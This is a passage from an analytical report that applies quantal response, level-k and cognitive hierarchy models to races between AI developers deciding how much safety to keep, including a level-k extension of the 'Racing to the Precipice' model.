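The risk-dominant action is the one that does better against a rival who chooses at random, so the principal branch must select the risk-dominant equilibrium. *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (Turocy, 2005) showed that this holds for any quantal response rule that satisfies a monotonicity condition, not only the logit rule. In the company race, the selected outcome switches from Unsafe to Safe at p = 0.660, in the middle of a range where Nash equilibrium allows both. The switch is abrupt when companies choose very precisely. At λ = 1, companies on this branch are almost always Unsafe at p = 0.65 and almost always Safe at p = 0.67.

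Zhang proved that the principal branch of a symmetric game ends at a symmetric equilibrium, so it does not settle who should yield in a game of chicken. In the earlier chicken example, each player's probability of choosing Safe falls along the branch from 50 percent to 40 percent, its value in the mixed equilibrium.

### When one developer errs more than the other

Laboratories and governments probably differ in how reliably they choose. In the symmetric company race, this difference affects whether a safe equilibrium exists. At p = 0.6, a company that never errs will stay Safe as long as its rival is Safe at least 67.8 percent of the time. The rival can reach that rate with a λ of 0.072, whereas both companies need 0.306 when they are equally precise. If the rival's λ falls below 0.072, the safe equilibrium disappears, however precise the first company is.

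Unequal precision does not change which equilibrium the path selects in this race. If one company is Safe less than 67.8 percent of the time, the other prefers Unsafe and so is Safe less than half the time, which makes the first prefer Unsafe too. So play cannot move gradually from the unsafe outcome to the safe one, whatever the two values of λ. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, proved a general version for two-choice coordination games. When both players lean towards the same equilibrium, enough noise in either player's choices leads to the risk-dominant outcome.

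The result can change when the two companies prefer different actions against a rival that chooses at random. Suppose that company A faces a maximum risk of 0.6, while stricter liability exposes company B to 0.9. Against a random rival, A prefers Unsafe by 5.7 points and B prefers Safe by 22.7. If precision (λ) rises at the same rate for both, B's stronger preference leads it to choose Safe more reliably than A chooses Unsafe. Once λ passes 0.033, B chooses Safe often enough that A prefers Safe too, and the path ends with both companies choosing Safe.

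Suppose B's λ stays at 0.02 while A becomes very precise. In the early stages, B chooses Safe at most about 61 percent of the time, which is too seldom for A, so A settles on Unsafe. B then has a slight reason to prefer Unsafe too, and if it later becomes precise, both end up Unsafe. B has by far the stronger interest in safety, but this leads A to choose Safe only if B acts on it reliably. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2018) derives a formula for the precision at which the direction of the path changes, which is 0.033 for company B with these payoffs.

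When the players' payoffs differ, the logit path doesn't always select the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if both players have the same λ. *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* (Zhang and Hofbauer, 2016) proves this, and *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* works out which equilibrium the path does select. A modeller can therefore rely on risk dominance when the developers are identical, but has to trace the path again if one laboratory has a lead or faces a different liability regime.

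### Temporary noise with lasting effects

Leonardos and Piliouras reached their result by studying players who learn to favour options that have given high payoffs but also tend to drift back towards random choice. In a large class of games that includes the company race, this process settles at a quantal response equilibrium. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2004), in *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*, found a similar kind of stability when players adjust their decisions towards higher payoffs with random error.

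Where such players end up can depend on their history, an effect called hysteresis. For example, two companies at p = 0.6 and λ = 0.4 might both play Safe 98 percent of the time. If a period of turmoil lowers their precision λ to 0.2, the safe equilibrium vanishes and they drift towards Unsafe. When λ returns to 0.4, they stay near Unsafe, because the unsafe equilibrium exists at that precision too.

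Yang and colleagues suggest using hysteresis deliberately. A planner could make choices noisier until a bad equilibrium vanishes, then withdraw the intervention. They propose a flat tax as one way to do this, since it shrinks all payoff differences and so acts like a fall in λ. In the company race at p = 0.9 and λ = 5, a temporary 10 percent tax on all the companies' earnings would lower the effective precision to 4.5, just below the level required for mutual Unsafe to remain an equilibrium. The companies would move to Safe and stay there after the tax ended. At p = 0.6, the same method cannot move them from Unsafe to Safe, because companies that start from noisy choice end up at Unsafe as the noise falls.

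These results apply only when companies make the same choice many times and adjust gradually. They don't apply to a country that decides once whether to accelerate, because it has no earlier equilibrium to remain in.

### When the least careful developer sets the risk

In the company race, a company that stays Safe avoids the setback even if its rival is Unsafe. But some dangers are shared, so everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer. Economists study this structure with the minimum-effort game. Each of n players chooses a level of effort, which here represents care, and receives a payoff equal to the lowest level anyone has chosen, minus a cost k, between zero and one, for each unit of its own care.

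No player gains by taking more care than the least careful one, since the extra care costs money and protects nobody. Taking less care than everyone else doesn't help either, since each unit of care dropped saves k but loses a full unit of safety. Every common level of care is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and all players prefer the higher ones. *Minimum-effort coordination games* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 2001) shows that logit errors reduce this continuum of equilibria to one. As the noise vanishes, that equilibrium approaches an outcome analogous to the risk-dominant one.

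A short derivation shows what decides the limit. A little more care at level x pays off only if all n − 1 rivals are above x. If F(x) is the probability that a rival chooses x or less, the payoff from a small increase is (1 − F(x))^(n−1) − k. Under logit choice, the probability density f(x) grows with x at λ times this payoff, in proportion to f(x) itself. Summing the changes from the lowest level of care to the highest gives

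f(highest) − f(lowest) = λ(1/n − k).

If the cost k times the number of developers n is less than one, the highest level of care is more likely than the lowest, and nearly all choices gather at the highest as λ rises. If kn is more than one, they gather at the lowest. With k = 0.3, two or three developers end up at the highest level, while four end up at the lowest. Neither the cost nor the number of developers affects the Nash equilibria.

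Laboratory evidence supports the role of cost. Goeree and Holt (2005) found that people playing minimum-effort games made less effort when effort cost more. A noise estimate from the two-player games also helped to predict behaviour in three-player games. However, participants could learn from repeated play, and the theory fitted the final rounds best.

The basic RAND model is a minimum-effort game with two players and two levels of care. If both players take care, they avoid the loss c, but each player who takes care gives up the gain g, so k is g/c. Mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium whenever c exceeds g, but the quantal response path leads to it as noise falls only when c is more than twice g.

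*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a similar-looking race with a slightly different structure. Each of N players chooses how powerful to make a technology. A catastrophe occurs if the most powerful version crosses an unknown threshold, so the least restrained player sets the risk for everyone. Otherwise, the players compete for a prize, and a player whose technology has power x wins with probability x^α divided by the sum of x^α over all players. A higher α makes a technological advantage more decisive.

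In any equilibrium without randomisation, all players choose the same level, because a player who lags behind can improve its chance of winning without adding to the danger. No restraint at all is always an equilibrium. A more restrained level is also an equilibrium if the player who values winning most has no reason to exceed it. There may be many such levels, as in the minimum-effort game. But restraint lowers a player's chance of winning by an amount that depends on how powerful the rivals' technologies are, rather than lowering its payoff by a fixed amount per unit, so the rule based on kn doesn't carry over.

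The difference matters most for the effect of adding competitors. Polborn finds that the safest equilibrium becomes safer, or at least no more dangerous, as players are added, provided no player values winning more than avoiding catastrophe. With more rivals, a little extra power is less likely to win the contest. In his numerical example, the danger is proportional to power, α is 3, and the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is then 6.7 percent with two players, 6.1 percent with three and 4.7 percent with five. These percentages are this report's own calculations, which check large increases in power as well as small ones.

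Noise can reverse that conclusion. In a two-player example with the same values, each player can choose only between a restrained technology with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a reckless one with twice the power and a 20 percent chance. A catastrophe counts as a loss of 1. Restraint is better by 0.074 against a restrained rival and worse by 0.031 against a reckless one. It is therefore better on average against a rival who chooses at random, so the principal branch leads to restraint.

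When three players choose at random, a player's two rivals are both restrained only a quarter of the time. Restraint is better by 0.066 in that case, but worse by 0.030 if one rival is reckless and by 0.022 if both are. On average it is worse by 0.004, and the path leads to recklessness.

This one example, with two levels picked for illustration, shows that the safest equilibrium can become harder to reach as players are added, even while it becomes safer. It doesn't refute Polborn's result about the safest equilibrium. But the favourable effect of extra competitors relies on an argument Polborn cites from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, that the best equilibrium is a natural point for players to coordinate on. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a later model in which competition among more firms increases the danger even without noise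 in their choices, because the industry has a fixed pool of resources and fragmentation shifts more of it from safety to speed.

### Does noise really choose the equilibrium?

The precise switch at p = 0.660 depends on treating the principal branch, the path that starts from random choice, as a prediction. This is a convention, since quantal response itself only requires behaviour to match expectations at a given λ. At p = 0.6, any λ above 0.306 allows a safe equilibrium as well as an unsafe one, and two laboratories that already expect each other to be careful have no reason to leave the safe one. Following the principal branch makes sense for experimental subjects who meet an unfamiliar game and slowly get better at it. Established developers start from existing habits, promises and reputations, so they may begin far from a 50 percent chance of either option.

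*On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) shows that games with a single Nash equilibrium, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma, may have several logit equilibria at intermediate precision. This does not happen in the company race, which has one logit equilibrium at every λ when p is below 0.515 or above 0.921.

Listing an option twice changed the probability of Safe in the dilemma, and it can also change which equilibrium the logit path selects. In an example from Hilbe, two players earn 180 each if they both choose a high option and 90 each if they both choose a low one, and one of them also has a safe alternative worth 40. The path leads to the high equilibrium, but it leads to the low one if the modeller lists the safe alternative twice.

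The company race has the same problem. If the modeller lists two identical versions of Safe, a company choosing at random is Safe two thirds of the time, and the switch from Unsafe to Safe moves from p = 0.660 to 0.603. Listing two identical versions of Unsafe instead moves it to 0.729. In the minimum-effort game with three developers and k = 0.3, the path leads to the highest level of care if developers can choose from a continuous range. If they can choose only the highest or the lowest level, it leads to the lowest, because two rivals choosing at random are both careful only a quarter of the time, which is less than k.

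Adding options that really differ has a larger effect. The table gives expected payoffs at p = 0.6, calculated here from the rules of the race, when Fernández Domingos and Han's two copying strategies are also available.

| Own strategy | Rival: Always Safe | Rival: Always Unsafe | Rival: Copy, opening Safe | Rival: Copy, opening Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 | 59 | 8.6 |
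| Always Unsafe | 48.6 | 27.2 | 47.4 | 27.2 |
| Copy, opening Safe | 59 | 16.6 | 59 | 26.6 |
| Copy, opening Unsafe | 101.8 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 27.2 |

The strategy in the last row earns more than Always Safe and more than its Safe-opening counterpart against every rival. Logit companies therefore choose it more often than either of those strategies at any positive λ, and as errors approach zero, both companies play Unsafe in every round. The safe equilibrium that required a λ of 0.306 in the two-strategy version does not return at any λ.

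At p = 0.9, the copying strategies have the opposite effect. Opening with Safe and then copying is at least as good as Always Safe against every rival and better than Always Unsafe, and precise companies end up playing Safe throughout. The outcomes at 0.6 and 0.9 thus match those the principal branch selected in the simple race, but neither case involves selecting between a safe and an unsafe equilibrium.

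In the larger game, both outcomes are still Nash equilibria when p is between about 0.652 and 0.756, a much narrower range than before, and errors narrow it further. Opening with Unsafe and then copying the rival never earns less than Always Unsafe, so noisy companies choose it at least as often. A company that opens with Safe does better against a rival that copies than against one that always plays Unsafe, which makes an unsafe population easier to leave. Above p = 0.692, mutual Unsafe can no longer be the limit of any symmetric logit equilibrium.

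## Level-k reasoning: thinking only a few steps ahead

Level-k models assume that players choose without error but may be wrong about what others will do, the reverse of quantal response. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson (1994, 1995) and Rosemarie Nagel (1995) developed these models to explain how people play unfamiliar games.

A level-k player best responds to a rival it assumes to be level k−1, while a level-0 player follows some simple rule, most often choosing each option with equal probability. We can therefore solve the model one level at a time, starting from level 0, without looking for a point where expectations and behaviour agree. Apart from ties, each level above zero has one best choice, so the model predicts a single outcome for any pair of such levels, even in a game with several Nash equilibria.

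### How many steps people take

The standard evidence comes from a guessing game. Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone picks zero. A level-0 player picks 50 on average, so a level-1 player picks about 33, a level-2 player about 22, and a level-3 player about 15.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran this game with groups of 15 to 18 people and a prize of 20 German marks, then about $13. The average first guess was 36.7 when the target was two thirds of the average, and 27.1 when it was half. Nobody in either version chose zero. Almost half of the guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, and at most a tenth were at level-3 or beyond. The best guess in the two-thirds game was about 25, so thinking further would not have helped, and a player who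 reasoned all the way to zero would have lost.

Results from other games are similar. In the 11–20 game, each of two players asks for an amount between 11 and 20 and receives it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (Yi and Wei, 2024) reports that 84 percent of the participants in the original experiment chose amounts that correspond to levels 0 to 3. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (Lin, 2022) describes two experiments with a logic puzzle in which players must infer something about themselves from what others do. About half of the participants could not manage two steps of reasoning.

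### Cognitive hierarchy

A level-3 player in the basic model thinks that everybody else is level-2, which is an odd thing to believe about a varied population. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let each player best respond to a mixture of all the lower levels instead. They assume that the share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

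where τ (tau) is the average level. With τ = 1.5, 22 percent of players are level-0, 33 percent level-1, 25 percent level-2, 13 percent level-3 and 7 percent higher. Players know the relative shares of the levels below their own but overlook everyone at their own level or above. A level-2 player therefore thinks that 40 percent of the others are level-0 and 60 percent level-1. As the level rises, beliefs get closer to the truth in this model, whereas in basic level-k they get further from it.

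Camerer and colleagues estimated τ separately for 60 games of various kinds. The median was 1.55, and half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. The model fitted better than Nash equilibrium in all five of their data sets. *Cognitive Hierarchy* describes the model as meant for one-shot play, before people can learn to reach an equilibrium. A country's one-time decision to accelerate AI development would fit that description.

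Leaders of companies and states may not think further ahead than students do. In the guessing games that Camerer and colleagues analysed, a group of 20 chief executives reasoned an estimated 1.0 steps ahead on average, about the same as German students, compared with 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. These were individuals answering a puzzle, whereas a company can spend months on a decision and hire game theorists to help. But Yi and Wei cite some evidence from real firms, a study of the Texas electricity market in which cognitive hierarchy explained the firms' behaviour better than Nash equilibrium did.

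### Three kinds of race

The table applies basic level-k reasoning to the earlier examples, assuming that level-0 players choose at random. The choices were calculated for this report from the payoffs given for each race.

| Race | Level-1 | Level-2 | Level-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma (p = 0.3) | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Coordination race (p = 0.6) | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Coordination race (p = 0.9) | Safe | Safe | Safe |
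| Chicken | Race | Safe | Race |

In the dilemma, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does, so every level above zero chooses it, and false beliefs about the rival don't lead to a worse choice. Only level-0 players ever choose Safe. With τ = 1.5 and a random level-0, 11 percent of all choices are Safe. Unlike under quantal response, this share is the same at every risk below p = 0.515, because players above level-0 respond only to which option is better, not to how much better it is. For the same reason, multiplying every payoff by a billion doesn't change their choices, so τ does not have the problem with units that λ has.

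### Chicken: who meets whom

Against a random rival in the chicken example, racing earns 2.25 on average and Safe earns 2, so a level-1 player races. A level-2 player expects its rival to race, so it chooses Safe. A level-3 player expects its rival to choose Safe, so it races. In general, odd levels race and even levels choose Safe. *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* (Levin and Zhang, 2022) finds the same alternation in a chicken game with different payoffs.

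When an odd-level developer faces an even-level one, the first races and the second plays Safe, as in a Nash equilibrium. Two even-level developers both play Safe and earn 3 each, although each expected the other to race. Two odd-level developers both race and earn nothing. Two level-3 developers, for example, would each race, expecting the other to play Safe. Both developers can also race in the mixed equilibrium or under quantal response, but there each knows how likely that is.

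A higher level is not always an advantage. A level-3 developer that meets a level-1 rival races and earns 0, while a level-2 developer would have yielded and earned 1. Yi and Wei found something similar in a market where a profit-seeking firm competes with a public body that tries to maximise social welfare. Welfare was highest when the public body reasoned exactly one level above the firm, and further levels could lower it.

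In the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5, developers in the chicken example choose Safe 41 percent of the time across the whole population, by this report's calculation, close to the 40 percent in the mixed Nash equilibrium. Camerer and colleagues explain a similar coincidence in games where many firms decide at once whether to enter a market. Higher-level players act as if they had seen the lower levels move first, and fill the gaps they leave. The average can therefore look like an equilibrium even though most of the players hold false beliefs. Because the match is only an average, it gives little assurance about a race between just two developers who both happen to be level-3.

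### The coordination race: every level copies level-1

In a coordination race, each player does best by matching the rival, so players at level 2 and above all make the same choice as a level-1 player.

A level-1 player's choice depends on how level-0 players are assumed to behave. If level-0 players choose at random, every higher level plays Unsafe at p = 0.6 and Safe at p = 0.9. The switch comes at p = 0.660, the same point where the principal branch of quantal response switches, because a level-1 player facing a random rival makes the comparison that defines risk dominance. Camerer and colleagues note this connection and add that people in experiments tend to choose the risk-dominant option in such games. Because both theories start from a player who chooses at random, their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

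Camerer and colleagues also study a stag hunt that has the same structure as the minimum-effort game with two levels of care. If taking care lowers a player's payoff by 0.3 and τ is 1.5, the model predicts that 89 percent of players take care in pairs but only 11 percent do in groups of three, because level-1 players then expect two rivals to choose at random instead of one. In experiments, larger groups do end up in the worse outcome more often.

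Now let level-0 be Safe with some other probability s. Setting the expected payoffs of Safe and Unsafe against such a rival equal shows that level-1, and everyone above it, is Safe when p is greater than

62.6 / (68 + 53.6s).

| How often level-0 is Safe (s) | Higher levels are Safe if p is above |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.921 |
| 25% | 0.769 |
| 50% (random) | 0.660 |
| 75% | 0.579 |
| Always | 0.515 |

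Mutual Safe and mutual Unsafe are both Nash equilibria only between the first and last thresholds. Anywhere in that range, a modeller can get mutual Safe by assuming that level-0 players always choose Safe, or mutual Unsafe by assuming that they never do. Level-k makes a unique prediction where Nash equilibrium does not, but the assumption about level-0 players determines which outcome it predicts.

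A unique prediction also depends on each player being certain that its rival thinks less deeply than it does. Levin and Zhang object that such a player never puts itself in its rival's position. In their alternative, a player believes that its rival is naive with some probability and otherwise reasons as it does. If the naive type chooses at random, mutual Safe between the two reasoning companies at p = 0.6 is an equilibrium as long as each thinks the other is naive with a probability of at most 64 percent, as calculated here. Mutual Unsafe is still an equilibrium too, so the problem of choosing between them returns.

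### What level-0 could be for a laboratory or a state

Random choice is the usual assumption because it is simple and carries over from one game to another. Camerer and colleagues call it a placeholder. It makes some sense for a developer that has no idea what its rival will do, but it is not a realistic account of how a laboratory decides to drop its precautions. Like the principal branch, it also gives different results if the modeller lists an option twice.

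Level-0 developers could also be assumed to keep doing what they do now. Nagel's experiment used a similar approach. Her groups played four rounds and saw the results after each one, and she measured steps in the later rounds from the previous round's average instead of from 50. The most common depth was still about two steps, although the guesses fell from round to round. In a coordination race, this assumption makes developers' future choices depend on their current ones. If they are Unsafe today, every level expects and chooses Unsafe until p passes 0.921. If they are Safe today, they stay Safe until p falls below 0.515.

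A third possibility is stated policy, where a level-0 company does what it has announced. Economists have used level-k to study games in which one player sends another a message, as Lin notes, and level-0 players in these games usually tell the truth. The effect of a promise to be Safe then depends on the type of race. In a coordination race with p above 0.515, a level-1 company believes the promise and is Safe too, as are all higher levels. In the dilemma, it believes the promise and is Unsafe anyway. In chicken, it races to take advantage of the promise, so a company that expects a level-1 rival would do better to announce that it will race.

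The level-0 assumption can differ between players. Suppose company A has a reputation for caution and company B for recklessness, so that A's level-0 is always Safe and B's is always Unsafe. At p = 0.6, a level-1 A expects B to choose Unsafe and does the same, while a level-1 B expects A to choose Safe and does the same. Each company acts against its reputation, and B gets 5.4 points. At level-2, both act as their reputations suggest. The rule that every level copies level-1 therefore holds only if the two companies' level-0s call for the same response.

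### Is level-0 a free parameter?

Critics can fairly say that a theory which allows any outcome when p is between 0.515 and 0.921 explains nothing. The modeller can account for Safe laboratories after the fact by saying that level-0 followed its promises, and for Unsafe ones by saying that it followed the trend.

The usual safeguard is to fix level-0 before looking at the outcome, using evidence from other games. Camerer and colleagues assumed a random level-0 everywhere and suggested that an average of 1.5 thinking steps (τ = 1.5) could predict behaviour in new games. This worked reasonably well, but in three of the games they examined, many people chose the Nash option even though no number of steps from a random start leads to it.

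Recent evidence makes it harder to justify using the same level-0 assumption across games. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (Wang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) identifies both what level-0 players do and what more sophisticated players think they do, using messages that teammates exchanged about what to choose. Actual and believed level-0 behavior matched in the guessing game but differed in a variant of the 11–20 game, where neither fit the standard assumption.

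Researchers have used at least two starting points for the 11–20 game. *General Social Agents* (2025) contrasts a level-0 that picks the highest or most obvious number with one that picks at random. Choosing a level-0 is harder for an AI race, because there is no collection of comparable past races to base it on, and the "most obvious" choice for a laboratory might be speed in one year and caution in another. A modeller can at least report the result for every plausible level-0. All of them give the same result when p is above 0.921 or below 0.515, and the table shows how much the result depends on the choice when p is in between.

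### When companies can choose whole strategies

Companies that watch each other can respond to each other's choices as well as commit to Safe or Unsafe. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, apply level-k reasoning to the choice of a complete strategy for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their 394 student participants played 25 repeated games, choosing one of ten strategies at the start of each. In the first and last games, they also reported what they expected others to choose. A level-0 player picks one of the ten strategies at random.

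The beliefs mattered because people at different levels could make the same choices. Someone who always defects might be level-1, because she thinks others choose at random, or level-2, because she expects others always to defect. Using both choices and beliefs, Gill and Rosokha could classify a substantial fraction of participants as level-1 or level-2. Level-2 was more common in the last game than in the first, and among people who did better on a reasoning test.

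The same approach works for the company race with Fernández Domingos and Han's two copying strategies added. At p = 0.6, a level-1 company facing a random choice among the four strategies opens with Unsafe and then copies its rival, which earns 54.5 points on average. The next best strategy earns 40.3. No alternative ever does better at this risk, so any two companies above level-0 play Unsafe in every round whatever level-0 does, even if it always plays Safe. With only the original two strategies, an always-Safe level-0 would have made every company play Safe.

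At p = 0.9, depth of reasoning begins to matter. A level-1 company still opens with Unsafe and then copies its rival, since this earns 39.4 points against a random rival, slightly more than the 39.2 from opening with Safe and copying. A level-2 company that expects a level-1 rival opens with Safe, which earns 22.4 instead of 6.8. Two level-1 companies are therefore Unsafe throughout and earn 6.8 each, while two level-2 companies are Safe throughout and earn 59 each. In the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, every level from 2 upwards opens with Safe. These figures are calculated here from the rules of the race, and the level-1 result would reverse if level-0 companies were Unsafe slightly more often. But if developers moved from level-1 to level-2 with experience, as the students did, this race would become safer.

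### Do higher stakes buy more steps?

A player may stop after one or two steps because its reasoning has a fixed limit, or because its beliefs about others give it no reason to go further. Liu (2024), in *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability*, distinguishes these two readings of a level. On the second reading, a laboratory of skilled strategists might still act as level-1 if it thought its rival was not thinking at all.

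In 2016, Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta proposed a model of endogenous depth of reasoning, in which players decide how far to think. As Evans and Prokopenko describe it, players behave as if they were weighing the payoff from another step of reasoning against the mental effort it takes. They therefore reason further when the stakes are higher. A player's own limit is separate from its belief about how far the rival will reason. According to Levin and Zhang's summary, a player who expects the rival to stop short of the player's own limit acts one level above the rival, and otherwise reasons up to that limit.

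Some evidence suggests that people think more steps ahead when the stakes are higher. Camerer and colleagues found that the estimated average level was roughly twice as high in guessing games that paid $4 per person in each round as in games that paid $1. They also found higher averages among people with unusual analytical skill, for whom thinking presumably takes less effort. An AI race has far larger stakes than any experiment, so on this account developers should think further ahead than students do.

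Deeper thinking would change little in several of these races. In the dilemma, and in the coordination race with two strategies and a common level-0, every level above zero makes the same choice. For example, if a level-1 company chooses Unsafe at p = 0.6, so does a company that reasons a hundred steps ahead. Deeper thinking can affect these two races only by reducing the share of level-0 players.

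In chicken, one more step of reasoning turns a developer that yields into one that races, or the reverse. Raising the stakes could therefore cause a collision or prevent one, depending on the levels at which the two developers started. The population average barely changes. In the cognitive hierarchy version of the chicken example, developers choose Safe 41 percent of the time when τ is 1.5 and 42 percent when it is 3. Extra steps can have a steadier effect when developers choose how much safety to keep rather than between two options, because each level may then cut a little more safety than the one below.

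## Races in which developers undercut each other's safety level

Real developers choose how much testing and security work to do, not just whether to take precautions. A developer that wants to win therefore only needs to be slightly less careful than its rival, and the rival can respond by cutting slightly more. Nash equilibrium describes where this sequence ends, but players who think only a few steps ahead may stop after a few cuts.

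### A race with a scale of safety levels

The best-known model of such a race is in *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, published as a technical report by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2013 and in a journal in 2016. Modellers still build on it, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits it with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

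In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions don't affect the risk of disaster.

A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams (not the constant 2.718 in the logit formula). A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

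μ determines how much a team gains by lowering its safety level. If μ is 0.2 and two teams start at the same safety level, a team that lowers its level by 0.2 is sure to win, even if its rival is much more capable. At higher values of μ, capability matters more and lowering safety helps less. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

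### Where the cutting stops

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues consider this close to the real situation, because developers know their resources but not how hard the problem is. Two teams have chosen the same safety level s, so each wins half the time. One of them considers lowering its level by a tiny amount ε.

- The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing to an equally safe rival is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es. The cut therefore gains εes/μ.
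- Half the time, the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. This costs ε/2.

The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(2e). Above this level, each team would gain by cutting safety, and below it, each would gain by adding precautions. If μ/(2e) is more than 1, both teams choose total safety. This matches the general formula in Armstrong and colleagues, μ/(en), when n = 2.

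For μ = 0.2 and e = 1, the equilibrium safety level is 0.10, so the race ends in disaster 90 percent of the time. Each team's expected payoff is 0.05, compared with 0.50 if both were fully safe. With five teams, safety falls to 0.04.

More information makes this race more dangerous. The chance of disaster rises to about 93 percent, whether each team knows only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leading team can be only as safe as its lead allows, and that lead is often small because both capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 0.2.

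### Stopping after a few cuts

Level-k teams don't look for a safety level at which both would stop. They only need the best reply to one expected level. Suppose a team at e = 1 expects its rival to choose t and undercuts it by x, where x is no more than μ. It then wins with probability 1 − (μ − x)²/(2μ²), so its expected payoff is

(t − x) × [1 − (μ − x)²/(2μ²)].

Against a fully safe rival at μ = 0.2, the team's expected payoff is highest when its safety cut x is about 0.15. This cut raises its chance of winning from 50 to 97 percent and its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.82. A cut of 0.20 would guarantee victory but reduce the payoff to 0.80, because the added danger outweighs the further 3-percentage-point gain in the chance of winning.

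A level-1 team that expects full safety therefore chooses about 0.85. A level-2 team expects 0.85 and chooses 0.70, and a level-3 team chooses 0.57. The table compares these choices with those under two other assumptions about level-0. The percentages show the chance of disaster if the team wins. All figures are this report's calculations from the published payoffs, with μ = 0.2 and e = 1.

| Assumed level-0 | Level-1 | Level-2 | Level-3 |
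|---|---|---|---|
| Fully safe | 0.85 (15%) | 0.70 (30%) | 0.57 (43%) |
| Any safety level, equally likely | 0.50 (50%) | 0.39 (61%) | 0.30 (70%) |
| No precautions | 0.07 (93%) | 0.09 (91%) | 0.10 (90%) |

In the second row, a level-1 team that chooses a safety level s near the middle of the scale wins with probability 1 − s. Its expected payoff is s(1 − s), which is highest at s = 1/2.

In the last row, teams' safety levels rise towards the equilibrium. A team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster if it wins, so a team chooses some safety even against a rival that takes none. It chooses 0.07 and wins only 22 percent of the time. In general, the best reply to a safety level t below the equilibrium is (μ + t)/3, and each step closes two thirds of the remaining gap.

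Approaching the equilibrium takes many more steps of reasoning when teams start from full safety. No team gains by going more than μ below the safety level it expects from its rival, since a gap of μ already guarantees a win. A level-8 team is the first to choose a safety level below 0.2, at 0.17, and a level-12 team still chooses 0.11. People in guessing games and similar experiments usually reasoned only one or two steps ahead. If developers do the same, starting from full safety, they stay at 0.70 or above, while Nash equilibrium predicts 0.10.

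This is reassuring only if both teams stop early. When a level-3 team races a level-1 team, its safety level is lower by 0.28, which is more than μ, so it always wins. The chance of disaster in that race is 43 percent, compared with an average of 29 percent for the two teams' figures. The team that reasons further determines the risk for both, and having more competitors makes it more likely that one of them will reason far ahead.

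### Noise on a scale of safety levels

Quantal response can also keep teams away from a safety level of 0.10. When the equilibrium is close to the bottom of the scale, teams have far more room to err above it than below it. These errors also change the other team's incentives, because a team that expects its rival to be too careful sometimes can keep more precautions and still have a good chance of winning.

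Suppose the teams choose among eleven evenly spaced safety levels from 0 to 1. Payoffs in this model lie between 0 and 1, so a precision of λ = 10 means that a team is about 2.7 times as likely to choose one option as another whose payoff is 0.1 lower. In the logit equilibrium for μ = 0.2 and e = 1, the average safety level is 0.44. The chance of disaster is about 69 percent, well below the 90 percent in the Nash equilibrium. It is higher than it would be if the winner had the average safety level, because the less careful team usually wins.

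Noise has the opposite effect when the equilibrium is total safety, because errors can then only reduce safety. If enmity is zero, both teams want the AI to succeed whoever builds it, and neither has any reason to take risks. Yet at λ = 10, average safety falls to 0.91 and the chance of disaster rises from zero to about 14 percent. Both results are calculated here. Adding noise to this model therefore does not always make the forecast more hopeful.

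The figures also depend on which safety levels the modeller lists, as Hilbe's point about duplicated options implies. An evenly spaced scale is convenient, but no evidence shows that laboratories see their options that way.

### How far people undercut each other

Experimenters have studied undercutting most closely in the traveler's dilemma, which Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994. An airline loses two travelers' identical suitcases and asks each traveler, separately, to claim an amount within a fixed range. It pays both the lower claim, plus a reward of R for the traveler who made it and minus a penalty of R for the other. Each traveler does best to claim slightly less than the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim the minimum. *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* calls this reasoning the "stairway to hell". The equilibrium is the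 same for any R larger than the smallest possible cut.

Monica Capra and colleagues ran the game in 1999 with claims between 80 and 200 cents. Holt reports in *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior* that the size of the reward, R, had a large effect on claims. When R was 80 cents, claims averaged about 120 cents in the first of ten rounds and approached the minimum in the last four. When R was 5 or 10 cents, claims started about a dollar above the minimum and then rose slightly.

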